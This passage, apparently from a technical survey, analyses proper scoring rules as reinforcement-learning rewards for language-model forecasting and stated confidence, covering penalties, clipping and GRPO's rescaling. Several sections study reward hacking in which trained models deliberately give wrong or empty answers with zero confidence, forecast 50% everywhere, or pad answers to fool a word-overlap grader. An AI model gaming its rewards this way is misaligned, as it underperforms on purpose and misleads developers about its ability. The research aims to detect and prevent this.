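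A reward of −1 for an invalid answer is safer, because no valid answer can score lower under the single-event Brier score. Turtel and colleagues use −1, as does *FutureWorld* (2026), which trains forecasting agents on questions about future events.

But a harsh penalty for invalid answers can make training reinforce a poor forecast in the same group. Suppose three valid answers earn −0.04, −0.09 and −0.36, and a fourth answer is invalid and earns −1. The group's mean is then −0.37, so training slightly reinforces the forecast that earned −0.36. Without the invalid answer, the mean would be −0.16 and training would discourage that forecast. This matters less as invalid answers become rare.

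A penalty for invalid text cannot stop a model from opting out by writing "50%". In one of Levy's experiments, models that could look up old versions of Wikipedia articles and were rewarded based on what actually happened consistently ended up answering 50% to every question. Levy blames the noise in single outcomes, and a later note adds that leaving in GRPO's division by the standard deviation weakened these results. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related difficulty, which is that models can earn reward without reasoning properly much more easily in forecasting than in other reinforcement learning tasks.

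### More than two outcomes

With K possible outcomes, a calibrated forecaster's expected score is lowest when all outcomes are equally likely. It is then −(1 − 1/K) under the full Brier score and −ln K under the log score, or −0.875 and −2.08 for eight outcomes. A score of −1 for invalid answers is therefore low enough to keep a calibrated forecaster from gaining by giving one under the full Brier score, however many outcomes there are. Under the log score, no single value is low enough for every K. If invalid answers receive exactly −(1 − 1/K) under the Brier score, a poorly calibrated model scores higher on average by giving one when its forecast is further from the true probabilities than equal probabilities are.

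On a yes-or-no question, the full version of the Brier score is double the other version. If a developer mistakenly combines the full version with the familiar −0.25 for invalid answers, a model will score higher on average by giving an invalid answer than by reporting any belief between 0.15 and 0.85.

A forecast for a yes-or-no question needs only one number between 0 and 1, since the other answer gets the remaining probability. With more than two outcomes, the stated probabilities can again fail to sum to 1. Lee and colleagues note that developers can split such a question into one yes-or-no question per outcome, but also that language models' answers to related questions are often inconsistent. If a program scores each answer with its own Brier score, the model gains nothing from a total above 1.

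Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, instead ask for all the probabilities in one answer, in the data format JSON. Their parser sets negative numbers to zero and divides the rest by their total, so inflating the total can't raise the score. It also checks that the answer is strict JSON, that all values are numeric and that they sum to between 0.95 and 1.05. Each failed check subtracts a third of a point. A model that writes 63 for yes and 37 for no therefore loses a third of a point for the wrong sum, but the parser still treats its forecast as 0.63 and 0.37. If the parser can't recover a distribution, the model gets −2, the worst full Brier score, plus any format penalties.

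Ye and colleagues prove that these penalties don't change which forecasts are best. The penalties can only lower the reward, so no model can score higher than one that forecasts as well as possible and passes every check. The proof assumes that such a model exists. It covers only the optimum, and the penalties can still affect what the model learns during training.

### Floors and clipping

Developers avoid the log score's infinite penalty in different ways. *Future-as-Label* clips probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999 before scoring them. Levy sets a minimum score of −5.

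For a yes-or-no question, clipping keeps the log score proper but not strictly proper, because all reports below the clipping threshold get the same score. If the threshold is 0.001, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.0001 gets the same expected score for any report up to 0.001, including the honest one, and no other report has a higher expected score.

Putting a floor under the score alone makes it improper. Suppose the score is log max(p, 0.001), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, and she believes an event is 99.95% likely. If the event happens, she scores 0 by claiming certainty and log 0.9995 by reporting her belief. If it doesn't happen, she scores log 0.001 either way. Ye and colleagues use a two-outcome example of this kind to prove that their own floored log score isn't proper. Their main experiments use the Brier score, which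 needs no floor.

With two outcomes the gain is tiny, at most about 0.001, but it grows when there are many unlikely outcomes. Suppose an election has one favourite with a 91% chance and a hundred outsiders with a 0.09% chance each. Each outsider's probability is below the floor, so a forecaster loses nothing by setting them all to zero. If she then gives the favourite 100%, her expected score rises by −0.91 ln 0.91, or about 0.086, so the floored score rewards her for claiming certainty when there is a 9% chance that she is wrong.

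A scorer can remove most of this incentive by raising every entry to at least 0.001 and then dividing each one by the new total. In the election example, the forecaster who claims certainty still beats the honest one, but only by about 0.0005.

Clipping may help for another reason. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* considers outcomes that are sometimes recorded wrongly.

In a toy example from a 2025 paper, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 5% of the recorded outcomes are wrong. A forecaster who reports the true probabilities averages a log score of −0.550, while one who clips them to between 0.09 and 0.91 does slightly better, at −0.545. Because of the errors, the probability that an event is recorded as having happened is always between 5% and 95%, and clipping moves the extreme forecasts closer to it. *Future-as-Label* could have the same problem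 in training, because it uses a language model to determine outcomes from later news reports, and the model may get some wrong.

### Five proper rewards compared

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, tested whether the choice of proper reward matters in practice. They trained OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B separately with each of five strictly proper rewards, using the same settings and the same 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events. They subtracted the group's mean from each reward but didn't divide by the standard deviation.

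Three of the rewards were the log, Brier and spherical scores. The other two come from a family that assigns a weight w(t) to every probability t between 0 and 1. If a forecaster believes q but reports p, her expected loss from misreporting is the integral of (t − q)w(t) from q to p, so the loss is larger where the weight is high. A constant weight gives half the Brier score. Beta(2,8) puts most weight on low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) puts most weight near 0.5. Under Beta(8,8), a forecaster who believes 10% and reports 0 loses about 0.0000004, compared with 0.005 under a constant weight.

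They clipped all forecasts to between 0.001 and 0.999 and set the payment for invalid answers no higher than the worst valid score. All five payments are also far below what a calibrated forecaster can expect on her most uncertain question:

| Reward | Lowest expected score if calibrated | Worst valid score | Invalid answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | −0.69 | −6.9 | −8 |
| Brier | −0.25 | −1.0 | −1 |
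| Spherical | 0.71 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Beta(2,8) | −0.12 | −0.80 | −1 |
| Beta(8,8) | −0.20 | −0.50 | −1 |

A developer can't copy a penalty from one scoring rule to another. For example, a reward of 0 is the lowest possible under the spherical score but the highest possible under the Brier score.

On 965 held-out questions, all five trained models had better Brier scores and lower calibration errors than the original model:

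| Reward used in training | Log score | Brier score | Calibration error | Average tokens | Invalid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | −0.513 | −0.1653 | 0.043 | 454 | 0.00% |
| Brier | −0.519 | −0.1648 | 0.057 | 1,089 | 0.00% |
| Spherical | −0.527 | −0.1680 | 0.054 | 363 | 0.02% |
| Beta(2,8) | −0.522 | −0.1677 | 0.045 | 790 | 0.00% |
| Beta(8,8) | −0.554 | −0.1731 | 0.095 | 2,692 | 0.27% |
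| No training | −0.559 | −0.1861 | 0.110 | 663 | 0.02% |

Beta(8,8) did worst, which is consistent with its weights. Only 28.5% of the events happened, so good forecasts were often low, and this reward barely distinguishes one low forecast from another. All the trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the original model did, but their calibration improved, so the shift was mostly a correction rather than a drift to extremes.

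The differences between the log and Brier rewards are less certain, because each row of the table comes from a single training run. When the same researchers repeated these two conditions with three random seeds each, the models trained on the log score had a better average Brier score (−0.1651 against −0.1662) and a lower average calibration error (0.043 against 0.066).

The difference between the two rewards was more stable when a statistical model was used to split forecasting errors into bias, missing information and noise. Training on the Brier score produced forecasts that carried more information about the outcomes, while training on the log score produced forecasts that were less biased and less noisy. Because averaging reduces noise, a developer who can average many forecasts might prefer the Brier reward. The log reward looks better for a single forecast that will be used directly.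 The evidence comes from one base model and one set of questions.

The original model already gave a valid answer 99.98% of the time, so the experiment hardly tested the penalties. They matter more for weaker models and for longer answers with many outcomes.

### A forecaster that finds its own evidence

In the experiments above, the model is usually given the news it needs. Ye and colleagues trained a model to search for it. Their system, AlphaBet, uses GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model with 106 billion parameters. For each forecast, it can search an archive of news articles published up to the forecast date, read them and run short programs.

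The training set contains 1,028 Polymarket events with an average of 5.5 possible outcomes. AlphaBet forecasts each event on several dates before it is settled, for 3,965 forecasts in all, and writes a group of 16 answers for each event and date. The reward is the full Brier score plus the format penalties, and it compares every forecast of an event with the same eventual outcome. Scoring repeated forecasts this way is still proper, because on each date the honest probability has the highest expected score given what the model has read, even though that probability may change as news arrives.

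Ye and colleagues tested the system on events from March to May 2026, using two question sets, Forecast-Dojo and FutureX. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the model's top answer was right.

| Forecaster | Forecast-Dojo accuracy | Forecast-Dojo Brier score | FutureX accuracy | FutureX Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 22.9% | −0.771 | 30.6% | −0.680 |
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 41.6% | −0.731 | 51.3% | −0.612 |
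| Trained on one date per event | 47.2% | −0.668 | 53.2% | −0.540 |
| Trained on several dates per event | 50.5% | −0.626 | 57.9% | −0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 50.0% | −0.624 | 58.9% | −0.497 |

Before training, the model picked the right outcome on Forecast-Dojo almost twice as often as chance, but it reported such poor probabilities that its Brier score was only slightly better than that of equal probabilities. After training, it came close to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Training on several dates instead of one helped most with early forecasts. It improved the Brier score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before an event was settled, and by 0.017 for those made in the last three days.

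To find out where the improvement came from, Ye and colleagues saved the articles that the model had found before and after training, and gave both sets to several models that couldn't search. The articles found after training improved the Brier score by 0.011 to 0.016, depending on the model reading them. With the same articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06. Most of the gain came from turning evidence into probabilities more accurately, which a proper score rewards directly. Without articles, the trained model was still ahead by 0.035, so some of the gain came from better default probabilities.

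Invalid answers became rare, but not under every version of the algorithm. In a separate comparison after 39 training steps, the model trained on the Brier score gave 3 invalid answers out of 3,188. It gave 121 when the researchers restored GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which they show can distort the probabilities that a proper score rewards. The model trained on the log score gave 13 without the division and 10 with it.

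## Answers with a stated confidence, 2025 to 2026

When a language model answers a question and then states its confidence as a single number between 0 and 1, that number is always a valid probability. But the theorem on proper scoring rules requires the scored event to be fixed, as it is for a forecaster who predicts rain and can't affect the weather. Here the scored event is "this answer is correct", so the model can change the event by writing a different answer.

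Developers want models to state their confidence because models rewarded only for correct answers become overconfident. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, however confidently the model states it. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used this reward to train the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. The model answered 63% of the test questions correctly, but almost all of its stated confidences were above 0.9.

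### A perfect score for a wrong answer

Rewarding the stated confidence with a proper scoring rule is the obvious remedy, but a model can then earn a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model honestly reports p, its expected Brier score is −p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0 at both p = 1 and p = 0. On a hard question the model can't raise p to 1, but it can always lower p to 0 by writing nonsense. The log score has the same flaw.

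Damani and colleagues further trained the model that answered 63% of the questions correctly, using the Brier score alone. Its accuracy fell to zero because it learned to write empty or trivial answers with confidence 0. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the same collapse in a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. After training on either the log score or the Brier score alone, its accuracy was at most 0.03% on each of four sets of questions. Yet the resulting models were almost perfectly calibrated. Their calibration error on the mathematics problems in BigMath was 0.0049, which is about the lowest confidence they could state.

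### Training only the confidence

One solution is to hold the answer fixed and train only the stated confidence, as *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) did with Meta's Llama-3-8B. The model wrote an answer, which the training program then treated as part of the prompt, and next wrote a confidence from 0 to 10. The program converted this confidence to a probability, clipped it away from 0 and 1, and rewarded the model with the log score, rescaled to between −1 and 1. Output in the wrong format earned −3, less than any valid confidence could earn.

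Before training, the model answered 63% of the questions in TriviaQA correctly, with a calibration error of 0.35. Bani-Harouni and colleagues report that training improved its calibration substantially, and that the improvement carried over to tasks it hadn't trained on. No reward encourages wrong answers, though training could still change the answers by accident because the same parameters produce both the answer and the confidence.

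The drawback is that the model doesn't learn to answer better. Its confidences may also carry little information. Damani and colleagues tried a similar method with the Brier score, rewarding only the model's analysis of its uncertainty and the confidence that followed. Accuracy held at 62.0% and the calibration error was 0.08. But correct answers had higher confidence than wrong ones in only 53% of comparisons, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing. Training the answer and the confidence together raised this to 69%.

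### Adding a reward for being right

The joint method of Damani and colleagues is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. It adds one point for a correct answer to the Brier score. A correct answer with confidence q then earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a chance p of being correct, the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

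The last term is best when the stated confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is correct, so honest confidence is still optimal. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. Nonsense with confidence 0 earns 0, which is less than the expected reward for any honest attempt with some chance of success.

The log score doesn't work in the same place. With one point for a correct answer, an honest model expects

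p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is negative whenever p is between 0 and about 0.65. For any question in that range, the model does better to answer wrongly on purpose.

| Chance of being correct | Brier alone | Correctness + Brier | Correctness + twice Brier | Correctness + log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
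| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Savage's convex function G, the honest forecaster's expected score, explains the difference. A bonus of λ points for correctness adds the straight line λp to G. The sum rises everywhere only if λ is at least as large as the size of G's steepest downward slope. For the Brier score, that slope is −1, at p = 0, so a bonus of one point is just enough. For the log score, the slope goes to minus infinity as p approaches 0, so no finite bonus is enough.

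RLCR has no margin for error here. The full Brier score is twice as large as the version RLCR uses, and a developer who combines it with a one-point bonus gets the rewards in the fourth column of the table. There, a wrong answer with confidence 0 has a higher expected reward than any honest answer with less than a 50% chance of being correct.

### Two experiments with the log version

Damani and colleagues first compared the two rewards on an artificial task. Five options have hidden probabilities, and the model predicts the next draw after seeing up to five past draws. The prompt also lets it answer −1 with confidence 0 if it is really unsure, and −1 is never correct. After training on 10,000 examples, the model trained with the Brier version was right 34.4% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.02. The model trained with the log version answered −1 almost every time, and its accuracy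 and calibration error were both zero.

At a 34% chance of being right, an honest answer has an expected reward of about −0.30 under the log version, so the result matches the theory. But the prompt described the exploit, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would find it without help.

The second comparison used HotpotQA. In training, a third of the questions came with both relevant paragraphs, a third with one and a third with neither. The last two columns below are averages over six other sets of questions.

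| Reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other accuracy | Other calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness + Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Correctness + log | 59.5% | 0.07 | 53.6% | 0.21 |

RLCR barely reduced accuracy and nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA. On unfamiliar questions it halved the calibration error, but the remaining error was still large. When the model gave different answers to the same unfamiliar question in separate runs, its confidences in those answers often added up to more than 1, although only one answer could be correct.

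The log version did slightly worse than the Brier version but didn't collapse, and Damani and colleagues found no sign of reward hacking. They suggest that hacking depends on the data and the size of the model. They may also have missed some hacking, because the HotpotQA test questions appear to have come with both relevant paragraphs, so a model that gave up only when the evidence was missing would still have scored well.

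### A test for any reward scheme

Tan and colleagues call this behaviour "confidence reward hacking" and work out which rewards prevent it. Let f(c) be the reward for a correct answer with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. They require that reporting confidence honestly maximises the expected reward, and that the expected reward for honest reporting rises with the chance of being correct.

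The second requirement has to hold everywhere, because a model can always lower its chance of success. A model with a 60% chance of answering correctly could answer seriously half the time and write nonsense otherwise. Its chance would fall to 30%, and a stated confidence of 30% would be perfectly calibrated. This increases its expected reward whenever the expected reward for honest confidence is higher at a 30% chance of success than at 60%.

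The requirement reduces to a comparison at a single point. The honest expected reward is

W(p) = p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p).

If honesty is optimal, the slope of the expected reward in c is zero at c = p, so p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p) = 0. These two terms also appear in the slope of W, where they cancel and leave

W′(p) = f(p) − g(p).

Under a proper rule, f never falls as confidence rises and g never increases. The gap between them is therefore smallest at confidence 0, and W never falls if

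f(0) ≥ g(0).

At zero confidence, a correct answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. Tan and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for proper schemes with smooth f and g. If f also rises strictly with confidence, the honest confidence is the only optimum and W rises strictly.

Under the Brier score alone, f(0) is −1 and g(0) is 0, so the scheme fails the test. Under RLCR both are 0, so it passes. Tan and colleagues write Brier-k for a reward of one point for a correct answer plus k times the Brier score. It passes only if k is at most 1. Log-k, which uses the log score instead, fails for every positive k because a correct answer with zero confidence earns minus infinity.

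An infinite penalty for a confident wrong answer does no harm. One scheme in the paper gives a reward of c for a correct answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. A wrong answer stated with certainty gets minus infinity, but the scheme passes the test because both rewards are 0 at zero confidence.

### An average over quizzes

These schemes are closely related to a quiz described in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a 2026 *Nature* article by Adam Kalai and colleagues. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold that the examiner chooses. Answering scores higher on average than "I don't know" only if the chance of being correct is above t. At t = 0.75, for example, a wrong answer loses three points, so an answer with a 75% chance of being correct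 scores 0 on average, the same as "I don't know".

Now suppose the examiner gives the quiz at every threshold, with weight w(t), and uses the stated confidence c to decide when the model answers. The model answers at every threshold below c and abstains at the others. Its total rewards are

f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt for a correct answer, and
g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ w(t) t/(1 − t) dt for a wrong one.

These rewards are the same as RLCR's when w(t) = 2(1 − t). When every threshold has equal weight, they are c for a correct answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, which is the scheme with the infinite penalty. The construction resembles the CRPS, which also averages over thresholds.

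Tan and colleagues prove that every scheme that passes their test is an average of this kind, apart from two constants. The weight in the average is the slope of f, and because the scheme is proper, this also determines the slope of g. The two constants are the starting values f(0) and g(0), which can be chosen freely as long as f(0) is at least g(0). Shuford and colleagues derived almost the same integrals in 1966 for student tests, but did not require that a better chance of being right earn more.

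A developer who wants a model to abstain when it is unsure can use Brier-k, whose honest expected reward is negative when the model's chance p of being correct is below 1 − 1/k. With k = 4, a model does better to abstain whenever p is below 75%, if the grader counts abstaining as a wrong answer with confidence 0. Tan and colleagues suggest subtracting f(t) from the reward for correct answers and g(t) from the reward for wrong ones. This puts the lowest point of W, the honest expected reward, at the threshold t, instead of the point where answering starts to earn more than abstaining. Applied to RLCR with t = ½, it gives an honest expected reward of (p − ½)². A deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 then earns 0.25, as much as a correct answer stated with certainty. If the grader counts abstaining as such a wrong answer, a model would do best to abstain from every question it wasn't sure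 about.

### Selective hacking

Tan and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model for 500 steps with each reward. The model stated its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, which they converted to a probability between 1/202 and 201/202. GRPO's division by the standard deviation distorts confidence, so they left it out. Some questions in their modified version of HotpotQA lacked one or both of the relevant paragraphs, as in the earlier study. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after training.

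| Reward | HotpotQA, both paragraphs | HotpotQA, one | HotpotQA, none | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 32.3 | 41.9 |
| Log-1 | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 27.5 | 0.0 |
| Brier-2 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 31.9 | 0.0 |
| Log-0.19 | 62.7 | 42.0 | 20.9 | 31.4 | 42.6 |
| Brier-1 (RLCR) | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 31.2 | 39.8 |
| c and c + ln(1 − c) | 61.1 | 40.0 | 19.2 | 31.7 | 29.2 |

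When the model was given no relevant paragraphs, its accuracy was 21% under the correctness reward, 20% under Brier-1, 10% under Brier-2 and 2% under Log-1. This order fits the theory, since giving up gives a higher expected reward than trying when the chance of a correct answer is below 50% under Brier-2 or below 65% under Log-1. The relative losses were also largest on the questions with the least evidence. Late in training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with confidence 0, though no prompt suggested it. This is better evidence of reward hacking than the results from the artificial task with five options.

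On DeepMath, a harder set of mathematics problems, both rewards led to total collapse, even on the easiest third of the questions. On the hard BigMath problems, the damage was much smaller than a 32% average chance of success would suggest, possibly because the model solves some of those problems almost every time and others almost never, so giving up on the latter would lower accuracy only slightly.

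Confidence measures alone wouldn't have revealed the problem on BigMath. Across all difficulty levels, the Log-1 model's confidences separated right answers from wrong ones better than those of any other trained model, because deliberately wrong answers with confidence 0 are very easy to tell from right ones. To detect the problem, a developer has to compare the model's accuracy with that of a model trained only for correctness, preferably at each difficulty level, since the average can hide a drop on hard questions.

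The log reward that the model didn't hack had a weight of 1/ln 202, about 0.19. It fails the test at confidence 0, but the lowest confidence a model could state was 1/202, where a correct answer earns slightly more than a wrong one. Log-1 had the same lowest confidence and the model still hacked it, so clipping alone doesn't prevent hacking. If ε is the lowest allowed confidence, the weight on the log score must be at most 1/ln((1 − ε)/ε). For confidences clipped to between 0.001 and 0.999, this limit is about 0.14.

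Passing the test doesn't guarantee that a model learns well. The scheme in the last row passes, but it reduced the model's accuracy on the hard DeepMath problems by almost a third, possibly because it offers little reward for trying. An honest attempt with a 30% chance of success earns 0.05 on average, compared with 0.09 under RLCR and 0.30 under the correctness reward. Giving up earns 0 under all three.

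Safe schemes also differ in which errors of confidence they penalise. On BigMath, the model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 32 percentage points when trained only for correctness. The gap was 18 points under a safe scheme designed to tolerate overconfidence, and 2 points under RLCR.

### Several answers at once

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended RLCR to questions where several answers are useful. For example, a doctor with incomplete information may want three possible diagnoses instead of one. The model writes K different answers with a confidence for each, and the reward is the number of correct answers plus the average Brier score of the K confidences.

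Because the Brier scores are averaged while the correct answers are summed, each answer effectively earns Brier-1/K, where the Brier score has weight 1/K. With three answers the weight is one third, well below the limit of 1, so a deliberately wrong answer is never advantageous. A separate format reward requires the answers to differ. If only one answer can be correct, it also requires the confidences to sum to at most 1, which honest confidences always do.

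Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers in one response and compared it with a model trained by ordinary RLCR and sampled three times. On DDXPlus, a set of medical cases with several plausible diagnoses, the new model found an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses per case, against 0.65 for the RLCR model, and used 510 tokens instead of 1,378. Its first answer was correct less often, 43% of the time against 55%. Both models were well calibrated on their first answers, with calibration errors of 0.01 and 0.02.

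On HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, the calibration error for the first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 under ordinary RLCR. The model's three confidences tended to sum to 1, although the correct answer was among the three only 27% of the time. If the true chances are 0.19, 0.05 and 0.03, reporting 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 lowers the expected reward by only about 0.06. Puri and colleagues found that training didn't correct this tendency.

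### Small models and fallible graders

All the trained models in these experiments had about 2 to 8 billion parameters. Tan and colleagues got largely similar results with two other small models, Qwen 3 4B and Gemma 4 E2B. Damani and colleagues expect larger models to be more prone to answering wrongly on purpose under a pure calibration reward. The 3-billion-parameter model hacked the log version and the 7-billion-parameter model apparently didn't, but the two studies also used different training methods, so comparing them can't settle whether size has this effect.

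The theorems also assume that the grader is right. If it isn't, a safe scheme rewards the model for making the grader as likely as possible to accept the answer, whether or not the answer is correct. Bani-Harouni and colleagues accept a trivia answer if its word overlap with the correct one, measured by the F1 score, is above 0.5. If the correct answer is "Paris", then "Paris London" scores 0.67 and passes. Their method doesn't train the answers, so it doesn't reward the model for exploiting this. Under RLCR with the same grader, a model unsure whether the answer is Paris or London would get a higher reward by naming both and reporting a confidence near 1. Damani and colleagues limited their mathematics training to problems with numerical answers, which a program can check almost perfectly, after finding that grading errors could make training unstable.

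## Rescaled rewards and forecasts that change the outcome, 2023 to 2026

A forecaster who reports a valid probability for a fixed event may still do best by reporting one she doesn't believe, if she maximises something other than her plain expected score. GRPO can create this incentive when it divides rewards by their standard deviation, and so can a contest that rewards only the winner. Misreporting can also be the best strategy when the forecast itself changes the event's probability.

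### How the division changes a Brier reward

In GRPO, a program scores every forecast in a group against the same outcome. The standard deviation of the rewards can depend on which outcome occurred, as in the example with three rain reports.

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.3, and the forecasts in a large group are all close to 0.3. If the event happens, raising a forecast improves its Brier score at a rate of 2 × 0.7 = 1.4. If the event doesn't happen, raising the forecast worsens the score at a rate of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. Under the plain Brier score, the expected gain and loss balance, because 0.3 × 1.4 = 0.7 × 0.6.

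The same rates determine how far apart the rewards in the group are, so their standard deviation is more than twice as large when the event happens as when it doesn't. Dividing the rewards by it makes the two rates equal, so raising a forecast now gains as much when the event happens as it loses when the event doesn't. Because the event happens only 30% of the time, lower forecasts earn more on average.

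In general, if the true probability is q and the forecasts lie close to r, the division gives weight q/(1 − r) to the event happening and (1 − q)/r to it not happening. Training then moves the model as if it were using the plain Brier score on an event with a different probability t, the effective target, where

t/(1 − t) = q/(1 − q) × r/(1 − r).

The odds of the target are the true odds times the odds of the current report. If the true probability and the current report are both 0.3, the target's odds are 3/7 × 3/7 = 9/49, which is a probability of 0.155. Once the report has fallen to 0.155, the target is 0.073. The target is always lower than the current report when the true probability is below ½, so repeated training drives the report towards 0, or towards 1 for events with a true probability above ½.

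Replacing the Brier score with another smooth proper score doesn't help. For all of them, the ratio of the two rates is (1 − r) to r, and the division removes that ratio. The resulting score behaves like the linear score from the first section, which rewards claims of certainty.

The calculation assumes that the forecasts lie close together. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the Brier rewards have the same standard deviation under either outcome, so dividing by it introduces no bias. The bias appears once the forecasts cluster around a value other than ½.

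Subtracting the group's mean is still harmless even though the mean includes the forecast's own reward. In a group of G forecasts, a reward minus the group's mean equals (1 − 1/G) times the difference between that reward and the average of the other rewards. Once the outcome is fixed, a forecast can't affect the other rewards, so subtracting their average shifts the expected reward of every possible report by the same amount. With 16 forecasts, the factor is 15/16, which only makes the training step slightly smaller.

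### Training with and without the division

Bereket and Leskovec (2025) tested the effect with a log-score reward in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. They first generated artificial yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate, and trained a minimal model that could output any forecast from 0.01 to 0.99. With standard GRPO, the model learned to forecast 0.01 for every category with a true rate below ½ and 0.99 for every category with a true rate above ½, as the odds formula predicts.

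They then trained Qwen3-4B on results from biology experiments. The model had to predict whether reducing the activity of one gene would strongly change a given pattern of gene activity in a cell. The table compares GRPO with three algorithms that don't divide by the standard deviation. One of them, the leave-one-out method, measures each output against the average of the other outputs.

| Algorithm | Calibration error, artificial questions | Calibration error, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
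|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| Leave-one-out | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| Proximal policy optimisation | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

Accuracy, the share of forecasts on the correct side of 50%, barely differs, so a developer who watched only accuracy would miss the overconfidence. It could be seen in the plain reward, because the GRPO model's average log score on held-out questions began to fall early in training. Bereket and Leskovec also checked whether clipping, which GRPO shares with proximal policy optimisation, contributed to the overconfidence, and found that it didn't.

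The division does much less harm when the reward records only whether an answer is right or wrong. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that GRPO then maximises an increasing function of the probability of a correct answer, so a model still does best by being right as often as possible. DeepSeek-AI introduced GRPO for mathematics, where rewards are usually of this kind, which may be why researchers didn't notice the problem until they used GRPO for forecasting.

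### More than two outcomes

Ye and colleagues extended the analysis to any number of outcomes while developing AlphaBet, their forecasting agent. Let q_k be the true probability of outcome k given the evidence, and let σ_k be the standard deviation of the rewards that the model's forecasts would earn if k occurred. In a large group, the division by the standard deviation moves the model towards the target

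t_k = [q_k/(σ_k + ε)] / [the sum of q_j/(σ_j + ε) over all outcomes j],

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The target equals the true distribution only if every σ_k is the same.

Suppose the true probabilities are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and ε is negligible. If the standard deviations are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, the target is about (0.67, 0.20, 0.13), which is overconfident. If they are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the target is about (0.33, 0.40, 0.27), and the second outcome gets the highest probability. Ye and colleagues prove that the target is at least as concentrated as the true distribution whenever more likely outcomes have smaller standard deviations. Otherwise, the division can flatten the forecast or shift probability between outcomes.

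The proof assumes that all forecasts in the group use the same evidence. AlphaBet searches for its own evidence, so two forecasts in a group may come from different articles. To test whether the division matters in practice, Ye and colleagues trained the agent with and without it under two rewards. The scores below were taken after 39 training steps, and invalid answers count as the worst possible forecast.

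| Reward | Division by standard deviation | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | −0.763 | −2.005 |
| Brier | No | −0.673 | −1.515 |
| Log | Yes | −0.779 | −2.127 |
| Log | No | −0.687 | −1.542 |

The untrained model averaged a Brier score of −0.731 on these questions, so training with the division made it worse. Invalid answers account for part of the loss in the first row but hardly any in the third, where they were rare. Among answers that were valid both with and without the division, the model's top choice was correct about equally often. Most of the damage was to calibration, because the forecasts had become too confident.

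Leaving out the division is an easy fix. Turtel and colleagues did so when they compared five proper rewards, to keep the scoring rule on its original scale. Another way to prevent extreme forecasts is to reward moderate ones. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains agents to state their chance of success, c, with a Brier reward plus a weighted bonus of 4c(1 − c), which is highest at c = ½. The bonus stops confidence from collapsing to 0 or 1, but it makes the score improper. With a weight of 0.1, an agent that has a 90% chance of success maximizes its expected reward by reporting 79%. If the division causes the collapse, removing it is the better solution.

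### Contests that pay only the winner

People also misreport under a proper score if they care about their rank instead of their average score. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters, one who believes an event has a probability of 0.8 and another who believes it is 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only when the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 0.95 instead, she wins whenever the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

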